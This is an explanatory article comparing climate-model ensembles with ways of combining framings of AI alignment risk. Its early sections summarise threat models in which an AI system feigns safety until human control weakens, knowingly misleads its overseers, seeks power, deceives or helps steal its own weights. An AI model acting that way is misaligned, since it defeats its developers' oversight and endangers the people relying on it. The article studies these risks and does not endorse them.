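# Multi-model ensembles in climate science and forecasting as a precedent for using several framings of AI alignment risk

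## What does it mean to judge alignment risk with one framing or with several?

A multi-model ensemble is a set of differently built models that researchers run on the same task and analyse together. Climate scientists use ensembles to project future warming because each model simplifies the climate in different ways. Political forecasters combine several models, or several people's estimates, for much the same reason. Judgments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) also rest on models, though usually informal ones. Someone divides the path to a disaster into parts, thinks about each part and draws a conclusion. Other people divide the same path differently, which raises the question of whether they should keep several divisions in use and combine the results, roughly as climate scientists do with their models.

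### The alignment problem and judgments of its risk

Alignment risk is the danger from AI systems that pursue the wrong aims. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned with a party, such as its developer, when it pursues what that party intends, and misaligned when it pursues something else. The alignment problem is how to build capable systems that are aligned in this sense.

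The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes two ways for training to go wrong. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but didn't make the answers right more often. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

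Neither failure is in itself a catastrophe, because a misaligned system may lack the ability to do much damage, and its developers may still be able to control it through safety measures. Judging how dangerous misalignment is therefore requires a view on several other questions. An alignment risk judgment is an estimate or verdict about how likely AI systems are to cause serious harm by pursuing aims their developers or users did not intend.

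Some of these judgments are given as numbers and others in words. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance that misaligned AI destroys humanity's long-term potential by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the AI company's deployed models carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control over AI "weakly plausible". They state that this phrase grades the evidence and is not a probability.

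Outside evaluators also judge alignment risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the results of a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Uuk and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose models lists loss of control among the four systemic risks that need to be assessed. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

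### Three ways to divide the problem

A framing, or decomposition, is a way of dividing the alignment problem, or the path to a catastrophe, into parts that someone judges separately.

One kind of framing treats the risk as a chain of steps that must all occur. Carlsmith uses six premises, from the feasibility of powerful planning systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and assigns each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The product of the six is the probability of the whole chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses three different steps: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity.

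Alignment risk can also be judged from a list of threat models, which are accounts of how harm would come about. The *Threat Model Literature Review* compares several and gives the strengths and weaknesses of each. In Paul Christiano's, training favours systems that seek influence, because a system without influence does well by pleasing its overseers. The trouble starts once society depends on such systems and they no longer benefit from pleasing their overseers. In Ajeya Cotra's, a company in a hurry trains one model on human feedback across many tasks, and the model comes to understand its own situation well enough to appear safe until human control weakens. Someone who works from a list considers each threat model separately, then estimates how likely it is that at least one comes true. They can't simply add the probabilities, because the threat models overlap.

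It is also possible to divide by cause. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the approach of Google DeepMind, which sorts severe risks from advanced AI into four areas:

- Misuse: a user tells the system to do harm, for instance to help attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving overseers confident answers that it knows to be wrong.
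- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to a single one of them would have prevented it.

DeepMind chose these categories to group risks that call for similar countermeasures, and Shah and colleagues say that the categories overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which is both misuse and misalignment. The categories also determine what counts as an alignment risk. Some harms that other researchers file under alignment, such as those from interactions among many developers and systems, count as structural risks here.

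Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, argued for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo expects that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to pursue a goal on its own, and from then on the two cases look alike. Ngo prefers to speak of misaligned coalitions, meaning groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge.

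### Structural and parameter uncertainty

A driver estimates how long a 300-kilometre trip will take by dividing the distance by her speed. She expects to average between 90 and 110 kilometres an hour, so her estimate ranges from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes. Her doubt about the speed is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model whose structure is taken as given. But the route may include a ferry that leaves every two hours, and her calculation omits it whatever speed she uses. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which parts and relations the model should contain.

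In climate science, Cael (2022) distinguishes uncertainty about what numbers to plug into the equations from uncertainty about what equations to use. The same distinction applies to a framing of AI risk. Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% while keeping the same six premises. Thinking more carefully about the probability of each premise doesn't settle whether those six are the right ones.

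How much this matters varies. Cael took simple models of the Earth's energy balance, added a switch that turned on one of several proposed feedbacks, and compared the versions with the temperature record. The best version still held less than half of the total probability. In projections with emissions close to current reduction targets, structural uncertainty about temperature was much larger than parameter uncertainty. But these models were deliberately simple. For complex models, Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues (2026), in *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles*, point to cases in which varying the parameters of a single model produced a spread similar to the spread among different models. They also warn that a multi-model ensemble mixes structural and parameter uncertainty in unknown proportions.

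People tend to leave out structural uncertainty because it is harder to measure than other kinds. Assessors of AI catastrophe are in a worse position than climate scientists here, because they have no long record of past cases to help them compare one framing with another.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Someone who knows of several framings can choose the best and follow it to its conclusion, or keep several and weigh what they imply. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, named these approaches in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking breaks a decision into key questions within a single model of the world, takes a best guess on each and accepts whatever follows. Cluster thinking considers which choice each of several perspectives supports, and gives more weight to the perspectives that seem more robust. A perspective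 can be an elaborate model or a crude observation such as "plans like this have gone badly before".

His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that funds research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for both, and heavily discounts the space charity's estimate because the work is speculative, the charity is poorly organised and experts are sceptical. The space charity may still win because the number of future lives is so vast. A cluster thinker makes the same estimate but treats it as one point in the space charity's favour, to be weighed against several better-supported points against it. The methods differ because cluster thinking caps the weight of uncertain arguments. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is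 ten times better.

One of Karnofsky's reasons for the cap is that a long chain of steps is fragile. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), which has ten steps, each of which Hanson thinks is 50% to 80% likely. Multiplying them gives a probability between about 0.1% and 11%. If one step's probability were really 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had missed an eleventh step, that estimate would be wrong by orders of magnitude.

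He also claims that cluster thinking is closer to the prediction methods that work. He writes that successful systems in finance, software and political forecasting generally combine several models so that no single one carries too much weight when it contradicts the rest. He relies on the election forecaster Nate Silver and, through Silver, on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on "foxes", forecasters who draw on many ideas. Karnofsky does not test the two styles against each other himself, so his claim is about as strong as the forecasting research behind it.

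Applying cluster thinking to AI risk takes some care. Karnofsky recommends it for reaching better decisions, which he says differs from reaching correct beliefs. One can choose the vaccines without a settled view on how likely space colonisation is, but an alignment risk judgment is itself a belief about likelihood. Cluster thinking also tends to come with what he calls regression to normality, which means demanding stronger support for stranger conclusions. The idea that AI might permanently disempower humanity is strange by most people's standards, so this practice would lower the likelihood they assign to it before anyone had looked at the details.

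Karnofsky acknowledges that drawback, and says he at first resisted some views about global catastrophic risks that he later came to regard as extremely important. He thinks the world has a greater shortage of sequence thinking than of cluster thinking, since an explicit chain of reasoning is easier to criticise and can reach unconventional conclusions. He uses sequence thinking to investigate and cluster thinking to make the final choice. On that view, people need to work through each framing of AI risk in detail before they can usefully combine them.

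### The argument from precedent

The case for using several framings of alignment risk can be put in four lines:

1. In climate science and in forecasting, combining differently built models, or forecasters who reason differently, improves judgment.
2. It does so for reasons that researchers can identify.
3. Those reasons also hold for judgments of alignment risk.
4. So people should judge alignment risk by combining several framings.

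There is direct evidence for premise 1 from forecasts that can be checked quickly. The National Research Council's *A National Strategy for Advancing Climate Modeling* (2012) cites studies of a European archive of seasonal forecasts in which the ensemble often outperformed any individual model. Alignment risk judgments are more like climate projections for the end of the century, which can't be checked within months as seasonal forecasts can.

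Premise 2 matters because a method's success in one field is poor evidence that it will work in another unless we know why it succeeded. If ensembles do better than single models because the errors of different models partly cancel, then the precedent supports using several framings of AI risk only to the extent that those framings err in different directions.

Most of the dispute will probably be about premise 3. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They declined to merge the grades into one estimate because no validated model specifies how the properties combine. They also note that validating their scoring rules would require an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is, and that no such standard exists. The eight properties are parts of a single framing, but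 anyone who proposes a formula for merging whole framings also lacks a standard to validate it against.

### Three meanings of "combining"

The argument's burden of proof depends on what "combining" means in its conclusion. Suppose one careful person applies three framings to the same event and gets probabilities of 2%, 10% and 30%.

She could average them and report 14%. The average makes sense only if the numbers describe the same event, and published judgments often do not. Carlsmith's figure is about existential catastrophe by 2070, the verdict from Bowman and colleagues is about one company's models as of summer 2025, and "weakly plausible" is not a probability. The world's climate models do run the same experiments, set by the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), yet climate scientists still hesitate to turn an ensemble directly into probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia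 of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* gives two reasons. The models share errors, and an ensemble like CMIP's gathers the models that happen to exist and was never designed to cover all the possibilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has therefore treated a range that contains 90% of the model results as only "likely" (at least 66% probable) to contain the real temperature.

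She could instead report the range, 2% to 30%, without picking a number inside it. Some philosophers and climate scientists read ensembles this way, as sets of outcomes that nobody can yet rule out. The range is then a lower bound on the uncertainty, because a fourth framing could widen it but not narrow it, and the true risk may lie outside it.

Or she could leave the numbers alone and use each framing to find what the others miss. Climate scientists have long compared models this way, and Carslaw and colleagues credit these comparisons with revealing systematic biases in the models. For AI risk, the method works even if the framings don't address the same event or give probabilities. For example, Uuk and colleagues set aside what researchers call passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems until oversight becomes impractical. Carlsmith's chain doesn't cover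 it either, because it is about systems that seek power, but DeepMind's category of structural risks could include it.

A framing can also leave out reasons for reassurance. The *Threat Model Literature Review* objects that Christiano's story does not explain why governments would fail to keep humans in charge of the military, and Carlsmith devotes a chapter to how people might notice and correct failures before they became permanent. Someone who searches the other framings only for extra routes to disaster will tend to be more worried than the evidence warrants.

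## How do climate model comparisons work, and why does the average often win?

Climate scientists can average their models because they put a great deal of work into making the results comparable.

### What a climate model computes

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the Earth's atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. It divides them into a grid of cells and stores several quantities for each cell, such as temperature, humidity and wind speed. The program uses the laws of motion, heat and radiation to calculate how each quantity changes over a short interval, then updates every cell and repeats the process until it has simulated, for example, a century. Scientists use the results to estimate statistics, such as a region's average summer temperature or how often it has droughts, rather than to predict the weather on a particular day. The most complete models, called Earth system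 models, also simulate the carbon cycle and other chemical and biological processes.

*Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2025) traces the structural differences between models to their grids, numerical methods and approximations of small-scale processes. Some models use a grid of latitude and longitude, whose cells get narrower towards the poles. Others cover the globe with triangles or project a cube onto it, sometimes with smaller cells over a region of interest. The models' equations describe continuous change, so each team must also choose a method for solving them in separate steps.

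Clouds and turbulence are harder, because much of what happens in them is smaller than a grid cell. Modellers replace such processes with parameterisations, formulas that estimate their combined effect from conditions in the whole cell. One team might calculate cloud cover from humidity alone, while another also considers how fast the air is rising. Both formulas may reproduce today's clouds fairly well but give different results for a warmer climate. Adjusting the numbers in the humidity formula can't make it account for rising air, so uncertainty about which formula to use is structural uncertainty.

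A more detailed model isn't always more accurate. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, note that only one model in CMIP's sixth phase represented soil microbes explicitly, and it was among the most biased in simulating soil carbon. This makes the best model hard to pick by its design, and scientists keep many in use. Katzenberger and colleagues count more than 84 global models from at least 43 institutes in the CMIP network.

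### How CMIP makes the models comparable

Systematic international comparison of climate models began in 1990 with a project for models of the atmosphere alone. CMIP followed in the mid-1990s and covered models that combine the atmosphere and the ocean. Its first phase consisted only of control runs, in which nothing disturbs the climate from outside. Later phases added experiments simulating past and future climates, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) came to rely on them for its reports.

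A modelling centre that joins CMIP7 first runs its model under 1850 conditions until the simulated climate settles. This can take thousands of simulated years because the deep ocean adjusts slowly. The centre then runs a required set of experiments called the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate).

| DECK experiment | What the centre simulates | Simulated years | Main use |
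|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial control | Constant conditions of 1850 | 400 or more | Measuring drift and natural variability |
| Historical | 1850 to 2021, with the known changes in greenhouse gases, volcanoes and sunlight | 172 | Comparing the model with observations |
| Abrupt quadrupling | Carbon dioxide jumps to four times its pre-industrial level | 300 or more | Estimating the eventual warming from added carbon dioxide |
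| Gradual increase | Carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year | 150 | Estimating the warming while carbon dioxide is still rising |
| Atmosphere only | 1979 to 2021, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice | 43 | Testing the atmosphere model separately from the ocean model |
| Three fixed-ocean runs | The atmosphere over a pre-industrial ocean, with 1850 conditions, with the human influences of 2021, and with quadrupled carbon dioxide | 30 each | Measuring how far each change upsets the Earth's energy balance |

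The run that quadruples carbon dioxide all at once makes it easy to measure how strongly each model responds, because the disturbance is large and simple, though unrealistic. In the atmosphere-only run, every centre uses observed sea temperatures, so errors in the simulated winds can't come from an ocean model.

The centres also use the same inputs. CMIP supplies datasets of greenhouse gases, volcanic particles, sunlight, land use and other outside influences on the climate, which modellers call forcings. Differences between the results must then come from the models themselves or from chance variations in the simulated weather. In CMIP's third phase, by contrast, each group used its own best estimate of past forcings.

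Models that share an input can also share its errors. In February 2026, CMIP (2026) told modelling groups that its historical ozone data did not join up properly with the pre-industrial data. The corrected version contained about 10% more ozone, and CMIP's leaders asked groups using the data to rerun their historical simulations if they could. A member of the research community had spotted the problem, and CMIP keeps the discussion public. Two files of future emissions also turned out to have zeros for all vegetation burning.

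Results also have to be comparable. The CMIP7 data request starts from a list of 132 basic variables. Each centre writes its files in a common format, registers its grid and describes its model on a standard form. Software then checks the files, and CMIP may remove those that fail. The data go into a public archive, the Earth System Grid Federation, where researchers who have no supercomputer can download and compare the output of many models. Dunne and colleagues point out that the modelling centres bear most of the cost, while the people who analyse the data get much of the credit.

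### CMIP7 in late 2026

In its sixth phase, CMIP endorsed 22 specialised comparison projects and tried to fit all their requests into one timetable. Modelling centres felt overloaded, and many hurried to finish everything in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment. CMIP7 requires less. Beyond the DECK, the specialised projects work at their own pace, and CMIP recommends a short list of optional experiments, called the Assessment Fast Track, that the IPCC will need for its seventh assessment. The list includes projections of future climate, predictions for the next ten years, and runs that change one influence at a time to find out how much warming or cooling each causes. According to CMIP, a task team proposed the first version in September 2023, and modelling centres and other researchers commented in two rounds. The working group that oversees CMIP received the final list in March 2024 and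 endorsed it.

In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expected more than 30 modelling centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data. The projections use seven scenarios of future emissions. In the highest, governments roll back their climate policies. In Very Low, warming is close to 1.5°C at the end of the century. CMIP encouraged centres to run these two first, so that researchers would soon have results from opposite ends of the range.

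A projection shows how the climate would respond if emissions followed a given scenario, but it doesn't predict which scenario people will follow. Framings of AI risk often combine questions about how a system would behave with questions about what people will do in a single chain of steps, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does when it includes people's decisions about deployment.

CMIP7 also encourages centres to give their models carbon dioxide emissions and let the models calculate how much stays in the air. Older simulations usually supplied the concentration directly. Calculating the concentration brings disagreements about the carbon cycle into the ensemble. When models in the sixth phase did this, their concentrations for 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high. The real value was just under 400.

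The main studies of how well a multi-model average performs come from earlier phases of CMIP because CMIP7 is too recent. The archive was not ready to publish CMIP7 data until 4 June 2026. A session on 16 November, described in EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026), covered results from data that centres had submitted or were about to submit. CLIVAR, an international programme of ocean and climate research, plans a workshop for January 2027 on whichever simulations are available by then, and gives the IPCC's deadline as 15 March 2027.

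### Ensembles built from a single model

Scientists can also make an ensemble by running one model many times. In an initial-condition ensemble, they change only the starting state. These small differences grow until each run has its own sequence of hot summers and cold winters, and the spread among the runs shows how much the climate varies by chance. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, they change uncertain numbers inside the model, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain. The spread then shows the effect of parameter uncertainty within one model structure. Some large projects combine methods, for example by running each of several models from many starting states. To distinguish these kinds of runs, CMIP labels every run with the model's name and four numbers that identify the variant's realisation, initialisation, physics and forcing.

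A multi-model ensemble usually has a much wider spread than repeated runs of one model. Christiansen (2021), in *The blessing of dimensionality for the analysis of climate data*, compared simulated yearly temperatures for the Northern Hemisphere between 1961 and 2005. In an ensemble of 100 runs of one German model, a run was typically 0.16°C from the average. In an ensemble of 45 models from CMIP's fifth phase, the typical distance was 0.67°C, partly because the models simulate different baseline temperatures for the Earth.

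The type of ensemble determines which errors an average can reduce. Averaging 100 runs of one model removes most of the chance variation but none of the errors that come from how the model is built. Only averaging across differently built models can offset those errors. Similarly, averaging many people's probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises would not make up for a missing seventh premise.

### How well the average has done

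Gleckler, Taylor and Doutriaux (2008), in *Performance metrics for climate models*, compared 22 models from CMIP's third phase with observations for 1980 to 1999. They used 22 variables, including rainfall, cloud cover, air pressure at sea level, and temperature and wind at several heights. For each variable, they put all the models on a common grid and measured the difference between model and observation in every cell for each month of an average year. They summarised these differences as a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared difference) and compared each model's error with the typical model's. They then scored the average and the median of all the models as if each were another model.

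The average and the median of the 22 models beat the typical model on almost every variable, and in most cases they beat every individual model. This was true both in and outside the tropics. No individual model was above average in every respect. For example, the British model HadGEM1 did well outside the tropics but not in them, while the German and Korean model ECHO-G did well only in the tropics.

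Temperature at an altitude of about 12 kilometres was an exception. Most models were too cold there at high latitudes in summer, so their average was too cold as well, and several individual models had noticeably smaller errors than the average. The best was the newer version of an American laboratory's model, in which the developers had reduced the cold bias.

Reichler and Kim (2008) tested 57 models from CMIP's first three phases on 14 variables, including snow cover, sea ice, rainfall and sea surface salinity. At every grid point, they squared the difference between the simulated and observed climate and divided the result by how much the variable naturally changes from year to year. For each variable, they averaged these values over the globe and scaled them so that the third-phase models had a mean score of 1. A model's final score was its mean over the 14 variables, and lower scores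 were better.

The average of each generation of models usually outperformed every model in it. The third-phase average scored nearly as well as a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a forecasting model with real measurements. The two studies scored models differently, so the result doesn't depend on one scoring method. But the studies aren't fully independent, because both used the third-phase models and some of the same observations.

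Both studies measured how well models reproduce the recent climate. Modellers had already used observations of that climate to build and adjust their models, and a model that reproduces it well may still simulate an unobserved climate badly. The average is also unsuitable for some purposes. El Niño, an occasional warming of the tropical Pacific, occurs in different years in different models, so averaging the models nearly erases it. Gleckler and colleagues left the average out when they tested how much the simulated climate varies from year to year.

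Reichler and Kim weren't sure why the average did so well. They suggested that the models scatter more or less evenly around the truth, so averaging cancels their errors as it would random noise. Later work has given a fuller explanation, which starts with arithmetic.

### What averaging guarantees

Suppose that the true value of some quantity is 3.0, and that three models give 2.0, 3.2 and 5.0. Their squared errors are 1.00, 0.04 and 4.00, which makes an average squared error of 1.68. The average of the three predictions is 3.4, and its squared error is only 0.16. The difference between 1.68 and 0.16 is 1.52, which is exactly the variance of the predictions (their average squared distance from 3.4). This works for any set of predictions:

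*squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the predictions*

To see why, write *t* for the truth, *m* for the average prediction and *x* for the prediction of one model. The model's error, *x* − *t*, is the sum of (*x* − *m*) and (*m* − *t*). Its square is therefore

(*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)².

Averaging over all the models eliminates the middle term, because the predictions' deviations above and below *m* cancel. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus (*m* − *t*)², and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the identity.

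A variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the ensemble average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual models. Rougier's proof of this in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error* also covers other scores, such as absolute error. It works for any convex penalty, meaning one where each equal step away from the truth adds at least as much to the penalty as the step before.

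This guarantee only compares the average with a model picked at random. In the example, the model that gave 3.2 has a squared error of 0.04 and easily beats the average. Someone who knew in advance which model was best would use that one.

More disagreement among the models doesn't necessarily help either. If the third model had given 8.0 instead of 5.0, the variance would have risen from 1.52 to 6.72, but the average squared error would have risen more, from 1.68 to 8.68, so the squared error of the average would have risen from 0.16 to 1.96. Averaging also helps little when all the models err in the same direction. If they give 4, 5 and 6, their average squared error is about 4.67, and the average prediction of 5 still has a squared error of 4.

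The identity holds for any numbers, including probabilities of an AI catastrophe, as long as they refer to the same event. If we score each probability by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the catastrophe occurs and 0 if it doesn't), the average of several framings' probabilities will score at least as well as the framings do on average. This part of the climate precedent requires no assumptions about how independent or how good the framings are, but the benefit is modest.

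### How an average can beat every model

In the climate studies, the average often beat every model in the ensemble, which is a much better result than the identity alone guarantees. This is possible because scientists score climate models across many places at once.

Three hypothetical models simulate the temperature in Lima, Oslo and Delhi. The first is 3 degrees too warm in Lima and exactly right in the other two cities. The second is 3 degrees too warm only in Oslo, and the third only in Delhi. Each model has a mean squared error of 3. Their average is 1 degree too warm in all three cities, so its mean squared error is 1. The average is more accurate overall than any of the models, even though in each city two of the three models are more accurate than the average.

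Each model here is 1 degree too warm over the three cities taken together. The average is too, so it wins without warm and cold biases cancelling. Climate models also share biases, and Rougier considers it implausible that these cancel across an ensemble. Rougier instead supposes that each model has an overall bias plus local errors that are independent from model to model. With enough grid cells, a model's mean squared error is then its squared bias plus the variance of its local errors. Averaging *k* models keeps their average bias but divides the local variance by *k*. If every model's bias is smaller than its typical local error, the average of a large ensemble will beat virtually all the models.

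Rougier tested this on artificial ensembles of 42 models, scored on only 22 regions. For each of 30 sets of biases that met the condition, the average had at least a 94% chance of beating all 42 models. When Rougier raised all the biases so that many exceeded the typical local error, the average usually no longer ranked first but still beat more than half of the models. Real models may meet the condition if modelling teams work harder on overall bias than on local errors.

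*Ensemble averaging and the curse of dimensionality* (Christiansen, 2018) offers a geometric explanation for why the average often wins. It treats each model's output as a point in a space with one dimension for every grid cell and month. In a space with very many dimensions, independent random points all lie at about the same distance from the centre of their cloud, and the lines from the centre to any two of them meet at nearly a right angle. Two models and the ensemble average therefore form a nearly right-angled triangle with two roughly equal short sides. By Pythagoras's theorem, the models are about √2 (1.41) times as far from each other as each is from the average.

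If the real climate is like one more point from the same cloud, it is also about 1.41 times as far from each model as from the average, so the average's error is about 30% smaller than a typical model's. The models would all lie at nearly the same distance from reality, so the average would beat almost all of them.

In the 2021 paper, Christiansen checked the triangle against 45 models from CMIP's fifth phase, using the average temperature of each place in each month. The models were on average 3.66°C from one another and 2.57°C from the ensemble average, a ratio of 1.42. Individual distances varied a good deal. Neighbouring places have similar temperatures, so the roughly 126,000 numbers from each model behaved like 25 to 50 independent ones.

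Christiansen's explanation assumes that the real climate resembles another member of the ensemble, while Rougier's assumes that the models' biases are small compared with their local errors. Rougier (2018) restated these conditions in *Comment on “Ensemble Averaging and the Curse of Dimensionality”*, a response to Christiansen. Both explanations require models to be compared on many separate quantities, but an alignment risk judgment is often a single probability for a single event. An average of several framings might still come closest to the truth, but the geometry gives no reason to expect it. The effect could return if people scored each framing on dozens of separate questions about AI.

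Although averaging models can give a low average error, Rougier notes that an average of possible climates isn't necessarily a possible climate. For example, if one model puts a belt of rain too far north and another puts it too far south, their average may have two weak belts that neither model would produce. Researchers who need a physically consistent climate, for instance to start a detailed regional simulation, are better off using a single model's output.

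### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

If climate models had independent errors, doubling the number of models would halve the variance of the average's error. Real models have correlated errors, partly because they share code and ideas, so adding models reduces the variance by less.

Take *N* models whose errors all have the same variance, *s*², and suppose that the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. To find the variance of the average's error, we add up every pairing of one model's error with another's, including each error with itself, and divide by *N*². The *N* pairings of an error with itself contribute *s*² each. The other *N*(*N* − 1) contribute *rs*² each. The result is

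*s*² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*.

The average of *n* independent models would have an error variance of *s*²/*n*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of models:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

For 20 models with an error correlation of 0.5, this is 20 divided by 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Error correlation | 5 models are worth | 20 models are worth | 100 models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
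| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of models in an ensemble can't exceed 1/*r*, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, the first five models provide most of the possible benefit, and adding another 95 raises the effective number by only about 0.3.

Christiansen cites several studies that found error correlations of around 0.5 among climate models. Correlations this high can arise even if the models don't copy one another. If the real climate is like another draw from the same distribution as the models, it lies some distance from the distribution's centre. Every model's error includes that distance, and this shared part accounts for half of the error variance. The effective number of two and the 30% smaller error are then the same result, because halving the variance divides the typical error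 by √2.

If the errors of AI risk framings are as strongly correlated as those of climate models, a handful of framings would provide nearly all the gain possible from averaging. After that, looking for a framing with different weaknesses would be more useful than adding another of the same kind. Nobody can calculate *r* for these framings directly, because there are no outcomes yet to measure their errors against.

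The formula also assumes that the errors vary around zero. Averaging does not reduce a bias that every model shares. Suppose that 20 models are all 1 degree too cold and also have independent errors with a variance of 1. The expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2 for one model and 1 + 1/20 = 1.05 for the average of all 20. Averaging a thousand such models would only reduce it to 1.001. Gleckler and colleagues detected the widespread cold bias in the upper atmosphere because they could compare the models with observations. We have no observations of the climate of 2100, so if all the models are wrong in the same direction, neither their average nor their spread will reveal it.

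## What does agreement among climate models show?

Suppose two dozen climate models all project more than 2°C of warming by the 2090s under the same emissions scenario. They may agree because the projection is right, or because they share a mistake. How strongly their agreement supports the projection depends partly on how the ensemble was put together.

### An ensemble of opportunity

Climate scientists call CMIP an ensemble of opportunity because it consists of whichever models the modelling centres submit. Any centre can take part if its model meets CMIP's standards, and nobody chooses the models to represent the range of reasonable ways to build one. CMIP is therefore more like a poll of volunteers than a poll of a sample drawn from the whole population.

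Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, attribute this to the project's history. Scientists set up CMIP to compare models and find their faults, and only later began using it to measure uncertainty. Each centre had tried to build the most accurate model it could, so the ensemble was what the philosopher Wendy Parker calls "a collection of best guesses". Best guesses tend to leave out the extremes; if every centre thinks a very strong warming effect from clouds is possible but unlikely, none will build it into its main model, and the ensemble will leave it out.

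The centres also borrow components from one another. Several climate models use the same sea-ice model, CICE. The European model EC-Earth combines an ocean model from France, a sea-ice model from Belgium and an atmosphere model from the European weather centre in Reading.

### Model families

Researchers have traced these connections through both the models' output and their code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, used output from control runs. They compared how temperature or rainfall varied across space and time, then used a clustering method to group the models that behaved most alike. Models from the same institution were strongly similar, as were models that shared a version of an atmosphere component and successive versions of one model.

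*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most models in CMIP's fifth phase had strong ties to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. Inheritance lets modelling centres keep what works. The fifth-phase models agreed better with observations than older ones did, and the poorest models had disappeared.

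Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, worked from the models' code instead. According to the science news magazine Eos, their family tree covers 167 models, 114 of them from CMIP's third, fifth or sixth phase. They concentrated on the code for atmospheric physics, because clouds probably contribute most to uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The models fell into 12 main families. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's *Climate model genealogy and its relationship to modelled climate properties* (2024), models with shared code tended to have similar climate sensitivities and therefore similar projected temperatures.

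Twelve families are not equivalent to twelve independent models, because models within a family can differ in important ways and separate families may still share errors.

### How many independent models there are

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to count the independent models in CMIP's third phase. They examined 24 models and 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloudiness, winds and the saltiness of the sea surface. For each quantity and season, they mapped every model's error by subtracting the observed average for 1979 to 1999 from the simulated one. They divided the error at each place by the natural variability there, so that errors in rainy and dry regions were comparable.

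The models' error maps looked alike. For winter rainfall, the average error map of all 24 models had a correlation of 0.81 with the most typical model's map and 0.52 with the least typical model's. Pennell and Reichler then removed the part of each map that matched the average to see whether the models had anything else in common. They used two methods to count the independent patterns that remained.

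One method starts with a table of the correlations between every pair of models. The eigenvalues of such a table are numbers that measure how much of the variation lies along each of its independent directions. The effective number of models is the square of the eigenvalues' sum, divided by the sum of their squares. For two models with correlation *r*, the eigenvalues are 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*, and the formula gives

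(2)² / ((1 + *r*)² + (1 − *r*)²) = 2 / (1 + *r*²).

Under the eigenvalue measure, two unrelated models count as 2, two identical models count as 1, and two models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6. This measure gives a higher count than the effective number that describes the benefit of averaging. For 24 models with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the eigenvalue measure would give about 3.6 models and the averaging formula about 1.9.

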